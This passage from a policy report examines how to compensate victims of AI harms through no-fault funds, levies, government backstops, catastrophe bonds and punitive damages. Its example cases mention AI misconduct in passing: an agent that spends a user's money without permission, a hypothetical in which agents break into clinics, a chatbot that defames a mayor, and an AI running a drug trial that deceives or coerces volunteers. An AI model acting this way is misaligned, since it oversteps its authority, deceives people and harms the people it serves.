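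This bargain works partly because the facts are easy to establish. Payroll records show the worker's wages, and an injury on the factory floor during a shift almost certainly came from the work. But a clinic that finds its records gone may not know whether an AI agent, a human criminal or a faulty disk was responsible. Vaccine injuries are a closer comparison to AI harms, because an illness that begins after an injection might have begun anyway.

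### How the American vaccine programme works

In the 1970s and 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove some American manufacturers out of the market and led the rest to raise prices. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) to keep manufacturers in business as well as to pay families, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview from the health policy research organisation KFF.

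HRSA (2025), the health agency that runs the programme, explains that the money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. The tax on a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25. The tax goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and now earns more in interest than it receives in tax.

An injured person files a petition against the government, not the manufacturer, in the US Court of Federal Claims. Government medical staff review the petition, and one of eight special masters, court officers with a role much like a judge's, decides whether to award compensation.

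The decision often depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine and gives a period within which the first symptom must appear. A shoulder injury, for example, must begin within 48 hours of the injection. If a petitioner's injury matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat this presumption only by proving that something else more likely than not caused the injury. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a petitioner whose injury is not in the table, or began outside the period, can still win by showing that the vaccine caused it.

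Successful petitioners receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no limit on the total. The award for a death is $250,000. The programme pays reasonable legal fees even when a petition fails, and lawyers may not take a share of the award.

A petitioner who loses can appeal to a judge of the same court and then to the Court of Appeals. Petitioners can also reject the programme's decision and sue the manufacturer, but the law limits what they can argue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot claim the vaccine's design was defective. Most people can therefore realistically get compensation only from the programme, although they keep the legal right to sue.

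### What the vaccine programme pays, and how fast

By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had compensated 13,310, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion.

Petitioners win more often today than an approval rate of 50% suggests. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, the programme dismissed 4,342 petitions, mostly from a backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which it found no credible evidence. Without those two years, the rate is 59%. In fiscal year 2025, petitioners won in 1,049 of 1,307 decisions, or 80%. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counted 1,452 successes in 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, or 85%. KFF suggests that the rate rose partly because the government added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. These injuries are also milder, which helps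 to explain why the average award fell from nearly $800,000 in 1998 to about $138,000 in 2025.

The number of petitions has been fairly predictable, staying between 1,029 and 1,300 in nine of the ten fiscal years from 2016 to 2025. In 2021 it rose to 2,057, probably because people hurried to file after the government proposed removing shoulder injuries from the table. A fund's administrators therefore have to forecast how claimants will respond to the rules as well as how many people will be injured.

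Payment is more certain than in court but not especially fast. A decision takes two to three years on average. The law still allows only eight special masters, although petitions have risen from an average of 466 a year in 2005–14 to 1,238 in 2015–25. The $250,000 limits have not changed since 1988, while consumer prices have more than doubled. The trust fund holds almost 15 times what the programme spent in 2025, so lack of money does not explain why the limits have stayed the same. Changing them would take an act of Congress, and none of the bills to do so has advanced. An AI fund could avoid these problems by linking awards to inflation and the number of adjudicators to the number of claims.

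### A second programme, for COVID-19 vaccines

People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them have to use a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which Congress created in 2005 for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023) reports that by February 2023, more than two years after vaccination began, people had filed 11,252 claims related to COVID-19 and the programme had paid none.

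By 1 June 2026, it had paid 60, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| | VICP, all claims since 1988 | CICP, COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 30,096 | 14,152 |
| Decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Eligible for compensation | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Who decides | Special masters | Agency staff |
| Proof of cause | Presumed for injuries on the table | "Compelling" evidence of direct cause |
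| Deadline for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from the vaccination |
| Claimant's lawyer | The fund pays | The claimant pays |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |

The higher standard of proof explains only part of the gap. Of the 7,298 claims that the CICP denied, 5,577 failed because the claimant missed the deadline or did not supply medical records. Even among the 1,566 claims decided on the evidence, only 7% succeeded. Some of the rest may have deserved to fail, since publicity about a new vaccine probably encouraged weak claims. But a claimant without a lawyer is more likely to miss a deadline or leave out a document, so paying for legal help could change the result even if the standard of proof stayed the same.

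The CICP was also far too small for the pandemic. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the programme received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to COVID-19. By June 2024, the agency running it had decided only a quarter of all claims, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. In July 2026, the government was planning a rule to add COVID-19 injuries to the programme, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The programme already accepts COVID-19 claims but has no injury table for them, so the rule would presumably create one.

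### New Zealand's scheme for all accidents

New Zealand has covered accidental injuries of almost every kind since 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body, pays for treatment, most rehabilitation and 80% of lost earnings up to a maximum, whether the accident happened at work, on the road, in hospital or at home. Employers pay a levy that varies with the danger of their industry, workers pay one on their earnings, and drivers pay through petrol and vehicle licences. Taxes fund cover for people who don't earn.

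In return, people cannot sue for compensation if the scheme covers their injury. Courts can still award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. According to *Should there be a strict liability regime for AI claims?* (2018), a note by the law firm CMS, the scheme has almost eliminated personal injury litigation.

Because the scheme covers accidents in general, a patient harmed during treatment does not have to show whether the surgeon or the software made the mistake, which is one of the hardest questions in an AI claim. But the scheme pays only for bodily injury and some related mental injury, not for stolen money or lost data, so the clinic in the invented example would get nothing.

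### Proposals for AI

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for harm that occurs in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products on real users under a regulator's supervision and with temporary exemptions from some rules. Tran gives four reasons. A state that designs and supervises the experiment helps create the risk. Victims could claim without having to trace fault through an opaque system made by several companies. Small firms, especially in poorer countries, would have less to fear from a single accident. People might trust the experiments more if they knew how to get compensation.

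The state's own part in the risk is a good reason to compensate victims of a sandbox trial with public money, but a much weaker one when a company sells a model to the public. The opacity argument is also incomplete, because victims who no longer had to prove carelessness would still have to prove that AI caused their loss, which is often harder. Tran leaves open whether the fund would replace lawsuits or supplement them, and how governments and companies would share the cost.

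Tran's 2026 paper on cross-border harm, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds considerable support among scholars for no-fault compensation for AI harms but much less for having the state underwrite it. Vaccines protect people who never pay for them, while AI companies mostly pursue commercial aims, so a public fund could make taxpayers cover the losses while shareholders keep the profits. It could also lead to a "race to the bottom" in regulation. Tran accepts an exception where the government is deeply involved, as in sandboxes or its own use of AI. The paper also describes how no-fault schemes set up by international agencies for COVID-19 vaccines reached people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts, but it does not propose an institution for AI.

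*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability (the stick), immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure (the carrot), and no-fault funds (the net). A fund helps most when the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. In one of Haykel's cases, from February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. A fund could compensate the journalist using a bank record and a log as evidence.

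Haykel thinks immunity is premature while AI auditing methods are still changing, because companies would get legal protection in exchange for tests that may miss the danger. A narrower immunity would protect developers only from lawsuits by customers who chose to use the product, and anyone else it harmed could still sue. Haykel also suggests making immunity conditional on both audits and contributions to a no-fault fund. The main obstacle to the fund is a lack of data for setting contributions and awards. Haykel would begin with a pilot in one area, such as unauthorised transactions by AI agents that handle money.

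### Which losses qualify, and on what evidence

A pilot fund for the invented industry could start with its small intrusions, which happen about 1,000 times a year and cost $200,000 each on average. It would need a minimum claim to keep out trivial cases. If costs follow the log-normal distribution described in the section on estimating, a $10,000 minimum would remove about 11% of the claims but only 0.3% of the money, so almost all of the saving would be in paperwork. The same minimum would exclude a claim for the $31.43 of eggs, so a fund for consumers would need an automatic procedure for small claims.

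The fund also needs a substitute for proof of cause in each case, and a table of presumed losses could provide one. Experts would study a kind of loss once, decide which signs usually mean that AI was involved, and write those signs into the table. Each claimant would then only have to show that the signs were present. An invented table might begin like this:

| Loss | What the claimant must show | Period |
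|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | An AI agent had access to the account, and the owner had not approved the payment | While the agent had access |
| Deleted or altered files | An agent had permission to change them | Up to 24 hours after its task ended |
| Break-in at a business | System records contain a pattern of commands typical of AI agents | Damage within seven days of the first such command |

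Under every entry, the fund pays some people whose losses AI did not cause. Suppose AI causes 1,000 break-ins a year. A wide definition of a break-in matches 1,500 cases, of which AI caused 900, so the fund pays $300 million and makes 600 mistaken payments. A stricter definition matches 1,000 cases, of which AI caused 800, so the fund pays $200 million and makes 200 mistaken payments. But the stricter definition also leaves 200 real victims of AI to prove their cases individually, compared with 100 under the wide one. Under proportional liability (see the section on liability), everyone would instead receive a fraction of their loss.

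Drawing the line is therefore a policy choice as well as a technical one. HRSA acknowledges that the government lists injuries on its vaccine injury table for both scientific and policy reasons. For AI, the choice should depend partly on who holds the evidence. A developer can search its logs far more easily than a clinic can, so the fund could presume AI involvement when a developer fails to produce logs that the law required it to keep. The developer or the fund's administrator could still rebut the presumption with evidence of another cause.

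An intrusion can go unnoticed for months, and a one-year filing deadline like the CICP's would exclude a clinic that discovered the theft more than a year later. Starting the filing period when the victim could reasonably have discovered the loss would avoid this.

Keeping the table up to date may be the hardest part. Any change to the VICP's table requires review by an advisory commission and 180 days for public comment. The government proposed the last major revision, which added shoulder injuries, in 2015 and finalized it in 2017. An AI table that took two years to change would describe models that few people still used. Administrators could be allowed to quickly add temporary entries that would expire unless a full review confirmed them.

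### Setting awards and the levy

CMS suggests paying from a scale, so that people who suffer the same damage from one incident receive the same amount. A scale is quick and predictable, but it fits bodily injuries better than business losses, which vary widely. The VICP's mixture suits AI better. The fund could reimburse documented costs, such as restoring data and notifying patients, and pay fixed sums only for distress.

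It could also cap each award. In the invented example, a cap of $1 million would reduce the total from $200 million to about $158 million. About 34 of the 1,000 victims would bear the whole reduction, each receiving $1.2 million less on average. They are the victims most likely to go bankrupt, so a cap makes sense only if they can seek the rest elsewhere.

Without a cap, the levy for the small intrusions is

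$200 million / 10 billion tasks = 2 cents a task

Adding 15% for administration brings it to 2.3 cents per task, or $230 million a year. A bad year could cost more than average, so the fund would also need the $52 million buffer calculated in the section on capital. Charging an extra half a cent per task for one year would provide it.

The 15% may be too low. In fiscal year 2025, lawyers received $64 million of the $207 million that the vaccine trust fund paid for claims, or 31%. If they took the same share here, $200 million of awards would require about $289 million, or 2.9 cents a task, not counting staff. Clear table entries would reduce the need for lawyers, but disputes over logs would increase it.

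This levy should not have to pay for the shared flaw, whose $40 billion of losses would produce 200,000 claims at $200,000 each. Even with the money, a body that decided claims at the VICP's 2025 rate would need about 150 years to decide them all. The CICP's experience suggests planning for such a surge before it happens. KFF describes a proposal for pandemics under which the government would fund a compensation system in advance and an emergency would activate it automatically. An AI fund would need something similar, with simpler rules for mass claims and money from outside the levy.

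### Who pays the levy

In the hypothetical industry, developers are the obvious ones to pay because there are only five of them and they can count tasks. They could pass the 2.3 cents on to customers, as vaccine makers do with their tax.

A flat levy would ignore differences in risk, as the vaccine tax does. Between 2006 and 2024, the VICP compensated about 3.1 petitions per million doses of influenza vaccine and about 0.4 per million doses of hepatitis A vaccine, yet both are taxed at 75 cents a dose. New Zealand's employer levies, which vary by industry, are a better model. An AI regulator could likewise set higher rates for riskier kinds of task. The section on keeping developers careful covers whether this would prevent accidents.

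Haykel warns that a voluntary fund would lose its safest members. Suppose the five developers perform 2 billion tasks each, but four of them cause $25 million of harm a year and the fifth causes $100 million. A flat levy of 2 cents a task charges each of them $40 million. Each of the four safer developers would save $15 million by leaving and paying for its own harm, and if all four left, the fifth would have to pay 5 cents a task. The levy would therefore have to be compulsory.

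Even a compulsory levy would miss some models. Nobody can count the tasks that people run on their own computers with an open model, so the regulator might charge cloud companies for computing instead, or have the other payers cover victims of open models. CMS also raises the problem of cross-border damage. A company might pay its levy in one country while its product causes damage in another that has no fund, or a fund with lower awards. Countries could agree that the fund in the victim's country pays first and then claims the money back from the fund that collected the levy.

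### Whether victims may still sue

Several existing schemes combine compensation with lawsuits in different ways. Haykel describes no-fault car insurance, which operates in twelve American states, and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund.

| Scheme | May the victim sue? | What it would mean for a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's accident scheme | No, except for exemplary damages | It accepts the fund's award |
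| VICP | Yes, but only after using the fund | It can reject the award and go to court |
| No-fault car insurance | Only for severe injuries | It can sue only if its loss exceeds a threshold |
| Oil spill fund | Yes, and the fund can seek repayment | The fund pays, then pursues the company responsible |

Another precedent, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, generally requires claimants to give up their lawsuits. It had awarded $18.56 billion by the end of August 2026 and was then deciding claims from before May 2025, according to VCF (2026). Taxpayers finance the fund, so companies don't pay more when claims rise.

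A complete bar on lawsuits would give AI developers the most certainty, but it would also protect a developer that knew its agents were breaking into clinics and did nothing. If lawsuits were unlimited, victims with strong cases would go to court, and developers would pay both damages and the levy. The oil spill model seems the best fit for small intrusions. A clinic would get its money promptly, and the fund, which has more expertise than a clinic and can wait longer for a result, would decide whether the developer or deployer had been careless enough to pursue. Any victim who did sue would have the fund's award deducted from the damages, so that nobody collected twice.

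### Fraud that victims cannot trace

The victims in the hypothetical fraud case in the liability section would have no system records to show, and the criminals may have used an open model that left no log with any developer. Even a generous table could not list a sign that would identify such cases.

New Zealand's approach could avoid this problem. The fund could pay all fraud victims, whatever tools the criminals used, and rely on statistics only to divide the bill. In that example, 1,400 people had lost $10,000 each, and AI had caused 400 of the frauds. The fund would compensate them in full, paying $14 million. AI developers would contribute $4 million, and banks or taxpayers would have to cover the other $10 million. Victims would not need to prove anything about AI, though developers would still dispute the figure of 400.

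Britain already has part of such a scheme. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Reimbursement does not depend on how the criminal wrote the message. The rule also gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, which an AI developer can't do.

### False claims and pressure to widen the table

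A fund that accepts evidence that is easy to produce will attract people who invent losses, and AI makes it easy to forge invoices and system records. Checking every claim thoroughly would bring back the delay the fund was meant to avoid. Random checks are cheaper but need heavy penalties to deter fraud. If the fund checks one claim in ten and always detects a false one, a false claim loses money on average only if the penalty is more than nine times the amount claimed.

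In the invented example, the 22% of claims above $200,000 account for about 78% of the money, so the fund could investigate all of those and check a sample of the rest. It could also compare each claim with the developer's logs, which a forger outside the company can't alter. The logs would be less useful for open models, and developers would have an interest in disputing honest claims as well as forged ones.

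The table is also vulnerable to political pressure. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants the VICP to cover autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. KFF reports that his allies have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions, and that critics fear covering common ones could make the programme insolvent. In an AI fund, victims' groups might press for broad entries and developers for narrow ones. The VICP's slow procedure gives some protection against both pressures, so if an AI table is to change quickly, an expert body that must publish its evidence should make the changes.

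### Harms without a standard price

Some AI harms are hard to value in money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely implicated an Australian mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing for defamation but never did. The harm from such a claim depends on who read it, whether they believed it and the victim's prior reputation, so a fixed payment would be too much for some victims and far too little for others.

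A fund could still set a tariff. The VICP pays for pain and suffering, which has no market value, and a modest payment for a false statement, together with a prompt correction, might satisfy many people. But a tariff would be dangerous if it replaced lawsuits, because developers would know exactly how little they would have to pay for ruining someone's reputation. Defamation and discrimination are better left to the courts, at least until there are enough judgments to show what typical awards should be.

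### Losing the facts that lawsuits bring out

A claimant in court can demand a company's internal documents and question its staff under oath. This sometimes reveals that managers knew about a danger, which helps other victims and regulators. A fund that pays without proof of fault has no reason to gather this evidence. Settlements further limit what can be learned from claims. About 60% of awards from the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program come from negotiated settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of compensated petitions doesn't measure how many people vaccines have harmed.

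Lawsuits are not a perfect source of information either, since most also settle, often confidentially. A fund can collect facts that no single case would reveal, because it receives every claim. HRSA publishes the number of claims and doses for each type of vaccine, so anyone can calculate a rate. For 2006 to 2024, its counts give about two compensated petitions per million doses, although its own summary gives approximately one.

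HRSA does not break those doses down by manufacturer, to protect companies' confidentiality. An AI fund that copied this would hide how often each developer's models cause losses, which is the most useful comparison. The law could require developers to hand over the relevant logs for every accepted claim and report how many tasks each model performed. The fund could then publish a claim rate for each model and investigate any increase.

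## Covering losses too large for the industry

The hypothetical insurance tower in the section on pooling pays $15 billion of the $40 billion loss from the shared flaw, leaving $25 billion uncovered. With a 2% chance of the loss each year, the uncovered part costs an average of $500 million a year, or 5 cents for each of the industry's 10 billion tasks. Customers could probably afford that, but a fund would again need 50 years to save enough, so someone has to be able to provide the whole $25 billion at once. A government can borrow it after the disaster, or someone can pay investors to set it aside beforehand.

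### How the American terrorism backstop works

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private funds cover. Insurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline, and that the Treasury pays part of insurers' losses after an attack.

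The terms in force until the end of 2027 work as follows:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of insured losses.
2. Insured losses from certified acts pass a trigger of $200 million in the calendar year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the lines of business that the Act covers.
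4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
5. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.

Suppose an insurer earned $5 billion of such premiums last year, and an attack costs it $6 billion. Its deductible is $1 billion. The Treasury pays $4 billion of the remaining $5 billion, so the insurer bears $2 billion in total.

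The Treasury then recovers some or all of its money, which is called recoupment. If the insurers' own share of the year's losses is below a threshold, which has been above $40 billion since 2020, the Treasury must recover the difference, or its whole payment if that is smaller. It collects 140% of that amount through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. If no other insurer had losses in the example, policyholders would pay $5.6 billion for the Treasury's $4 billion. Recovering anything beyond the threshold is optional, so taxpayers may bear much of the cost of an enormous attack.

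No certified attack has ever triggered the programme (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), so nobody knows how well these steps would work. It is also uncertain whether the Treasury would certify an attack. It never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, although few people doubted that it was terrorism.

Congress is close to renewing the Act until 2034. The House passed a bill 373 to 15 on 29 June, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). That bill would raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029. The Senate passed a different bill by unanimous consent on 28 September, and Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (2026) lists it on the House schedule for 8 December. If the House passes it unchanged, it will need only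 the president's signature.

The expiry date matters because insurers prepare for it. When the Act briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators took effect automatically and made terrorism cover effectively unavailable, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Many insurers now have approval for AI exclusions, so cover that depended on a temporary AI backstop could disappear just as quickly.

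TRIA itself would not pay for losses from the shared flaw. CSIS notes that TRIA applies to cyberattacks the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but a defect nobody exploited is not an attack. In a comment to the Treasury, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that terrorism is probably only a fraction of the cyber risk companies want to insure, and that Congress should create a separate federal reinsurance programme for the rest.

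### Why a free promise is a subsidy

Insurers pay the Treasury nothing in advance for TRIA's protection. If the government promised to pay the tower's missing $25 billion on the same terms, it would pay nothing in 98% of years, but its average cost would be $500 million a year. A private reinsurer would charge more because it would also have to hold about $25 billion, which adds $1.25 billion a year at a holding cost of 5%. The free promise could therefore save the developers as much as $1.75 billion a year compared with buying the same cover.

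A government backstop can have a large expected cost even if it never pays out. If a government had guaranteed the invented $25 billion for 24 years without charging for it, with a 2% chance of paying each year, it would have had about a 62% chance of never paying (0.98^24), but the expected cost would have been $12 billion. Sam Whitfield of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whom Hemenway quotes, says that TRIA has operated for more than two decades "at virtually no cost to taxpayers", but that record doesn't show that its expected cost was low. CSIS similarly writes that an AI backstop would cost nothing if it never triggered, but legislators have to decide whether to create one before they know whether it will.

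Recoupment requires the industry to repay part of the government's support. To recover $25 billion over ten years, the government would have to charge 25 cents a task, or 35 cents if it collected 140% as TRIA does. If the disaster halved the use of AI, the 35-cent charge would have to double to 70 cents. The developer that caused the loss might no longer exist, and its rivals and their customers would then repay the whole amount.

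A government backstop does not necessarily lose money. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system for nuclear power has earned the US government modest net revenue, though no accident has yet exhausted even the first layer of private insurance.

### Federal backstops for AI

Stetler's industry pool would pay only for recurring losses, so his federal reinsurance would start paying at a lower level of loss than a backstop above the hypothetical insurance tower. If private insurers covered $1 billion of the losses from the shared flaw, the government would cover the remaining $39 billion, at an expected cost of $780 million a year. Stetler also proposes eligibility criteria that regulators could adapt over time, so the government could make safety practices a condition of cover.

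The CSIS plan follows Price-Anderson more closely and uses more industry money before government money. Using figures from Trout and colleagues, it suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, $19.5 billion of the loss from the shared flaw would fall to the government. CSIS prefers this to TRIA's structure, which Trout and colleagues regard as a subsidy that has encouraged moral hazard. TRIA's 80% federal share would also suit AI badly, because applying it to the uncovered $25 billion would leave another $5 billion to developers that had just paid $15 billion.

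CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. The incident database described in the section on estimating would come first. State and federal officials would also identify which AI losses insurers exclude, so Congress could see what needs covering. The law would have to define the kind of model failure that counts, the total loss that triggers payment, and the official who certifies it. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties settled only in January 2024.

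The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks, and existing policies already pay some AI claims. Their argument is more persuasive for the small intrusions than for a $40 billion loss. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that a TRIA-style backstop has the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. Congress passed TRIA 14 months after the September 11 attacks, and a bill drafted in advance could shorten that delay.

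Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also borrows from Price-Anderson but considers a wider range of products, including autonomous vehicles and risk-management tools in health care. Its proposed pricing model would give the government a basis for charging in advance. Some of these products would cause frequent, modest losses that private insurers could handle, so a government insurer might displace private insurers unnecessarily.

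An earlier paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), puts the most emphasis on charging developers before a loss occurs. Developers would have to buy indemnity from the government for risks that no private insurer can carry, at a fee based on each developer's risk. Since no loss record exists, experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. For the missing $25 billion, an estimated 2% annual chance of loss would imply total fees of $500 million a year. A tenfold error in that estimate would make the fees wrong by the same factor.

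| Design | Who pays before a disaster | Who pays for the extreme loss |
|---|---|---|
| TRIA | Policyholders pay insurers, but nobody pays the Treasury | Insurers and the Treasury, which then recovers some or all of its share from policyholders |
| Stetler | Developers pay for private insurance and the pool | The federal government, above private cover |
| CSIS | Developers pay for private cover | All developers through the pool, then the government |
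| Henson | Those the government insures, at a price from a model | The government |
| Trout's 2024 paper | Developers pay the government a fee based on risk | The government |

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond is a loan that the borrower does not have to repay in full if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose a version for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

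A developer would set up a separate company to issue catastrophe bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest each year. If the disaster covered by the bonds happened before they matured, the company would release some or all of the money for payouts, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back at maturity. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, payouts wouldn't depend on whether the developer could still pay, as they would with a retrospective premium.

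The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and other large investors, including funds that specialise in insurance risks. Many of them like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI disaster would probably push AI shares down. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks, though such bets have their own costs.

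Investors want much more than the expected loss, especially for a risk with no track record. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

coupon = p + m × p

Here p is the expected annual loss as a share of the money invested, and m is a multiple that compensates investors for the risk. With p at 2% and m between 4 and 6, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required coverage and investors gained confidence.

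Even $5 billion would cover only a fifth of the missing $25 billion. Covering the whole gap would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, five to seven times the expected loss. It would also require investors to buy bonds for this one flaw worth about half of the entire catastrophe bond market, which passed $50 billion in 2025, according to the trade publication Artemis.

Bond prices could still help indicate risk. Rearranging the formula gives p = coupon / (1 + m), so a 25% coupon implies a 5% expected loss if m is 4 but only 2% if m is 11.5, and nobody can observe m directly. Reti and Weil argue that unsold bonds would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed, but investors might also have avoided the bonds because they were unfamiliar and had little loss history. Comparing developers' bond prices is more reliable than interpreting one price alone. If investors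 demanded a 20% coupon from one developer and 10% from another on identical terms, they would probably consider the first about twice as risky, whatever the value of m.

The bond also has to specify what counts as a disaster. Payment could depend on damages awarded by a court, which would be accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, called a trigger, which would be quick but might not match the harm. Suppose a bond pays when a model gains unauthorised access to 10,000 computer systems. It would pay nothing if a defect instead deleted the records of 2,000 hospitals, but investors would lose their money if a harmless scan entered 10,000 systems. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies it as a weakness of AI bonds and notes that no AI-specific trigger exists. Earthquake bonds can use readings from independent seismologists, but much of the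 evidence about an AI failure would be in the developer's own logs.

A bond could also pay out when total AI losses across the industry pass a set amount. That avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but investors in a careful developer's bond could lose money because another developer was careless. To limit this problem, Reti and Weil would use an independent safety index to adjust the coupon on each developer's bond. They also suggest a compromise on timing: a measurable failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. Victims would know the money was safe but would still have to wait for the court's decision.

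### Losses that money cannot repair

All these schemes assume that someone is left to pay and someone to receive the money, which would not be true after human extinction. A fund can pay to restore a clinic's records, but it can't bring back patients who died. An engineered pandemic could also disable the courts and banks that a fund needs to make payments.

Putting a price on extinction does not solve this. At $10 million a life, close to the values American agencies use to assess safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. That leaves out everyone who would have lived later. A one-in-a-million chance each year would then have an expected cost of $80 billion a year, and a one-in-a-billion chance $80 million. The first figure would close the invented industry and the second would hardly affect it, but the methods in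 the section on estimating could not reliably tell the two probabilities apart.

A regulator who suspects a risk of this kind should therefore prevent or halt the activity until there is good evidence that it is safe, rather than charge for it and let it continue. A halt deprives people of whatever benefits the model would have brought, and the suspicion may be wrong, but the regulator can lift a mistaken halt. Trout, who favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes, accepts that regulating through insurance always has difficulty with long-tail risks and with harms that nobody can trace to a cause.

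### Punitive damages as an advance payment

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal those risks. Courts normally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition for such cases. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. They become ill and sue. A court can compensate them for the illness, but the case also shows that the developer released a system that it could not control and that might have done far more harm.

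The extra damages are meant to add up to the expected harm from the uninsurable risk. If the disaster has a yearly chance p and would cost H, and n revealing cases succeed each year on average, then

punitive damages per case = p × H / n

Suppose a $10 trillion disaster has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If five lawsuits a year succeeded, each would carry $20 million in punitive damages. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save the developer $50 million a year, provided that courts noticed the improvement. If only one lawsuit succeeded every ten years, the award would have to be $1 billion.

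American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the drug-trial victims had lost $200,000 in total, a $20 million award would be 100 times their compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's awards would be for harm that nobody has suffered yet. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice, but it could not remove these constitutional limits.

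Courts would also have to estimate p, and a tenfold error would turn the $20 million into $2 million or $200 million. Rare, very large awards could exceed what a developer can pay, which brings back the judgment-proof problem, and some states do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk behind them. And a model might behave well until it causes a disaster, leaving no earlier case in which to award damages. The proposal is more promising for risks that produce frequent near misses, where even a rough charge could be better than none.

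### When lenders expect a rescue

A government may also have to pay for losses it never promised to cover. If hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a developer's models, officials may feel unable to let the developer close. Before the American government rescued them in 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors that the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates because they expected the government to step in.

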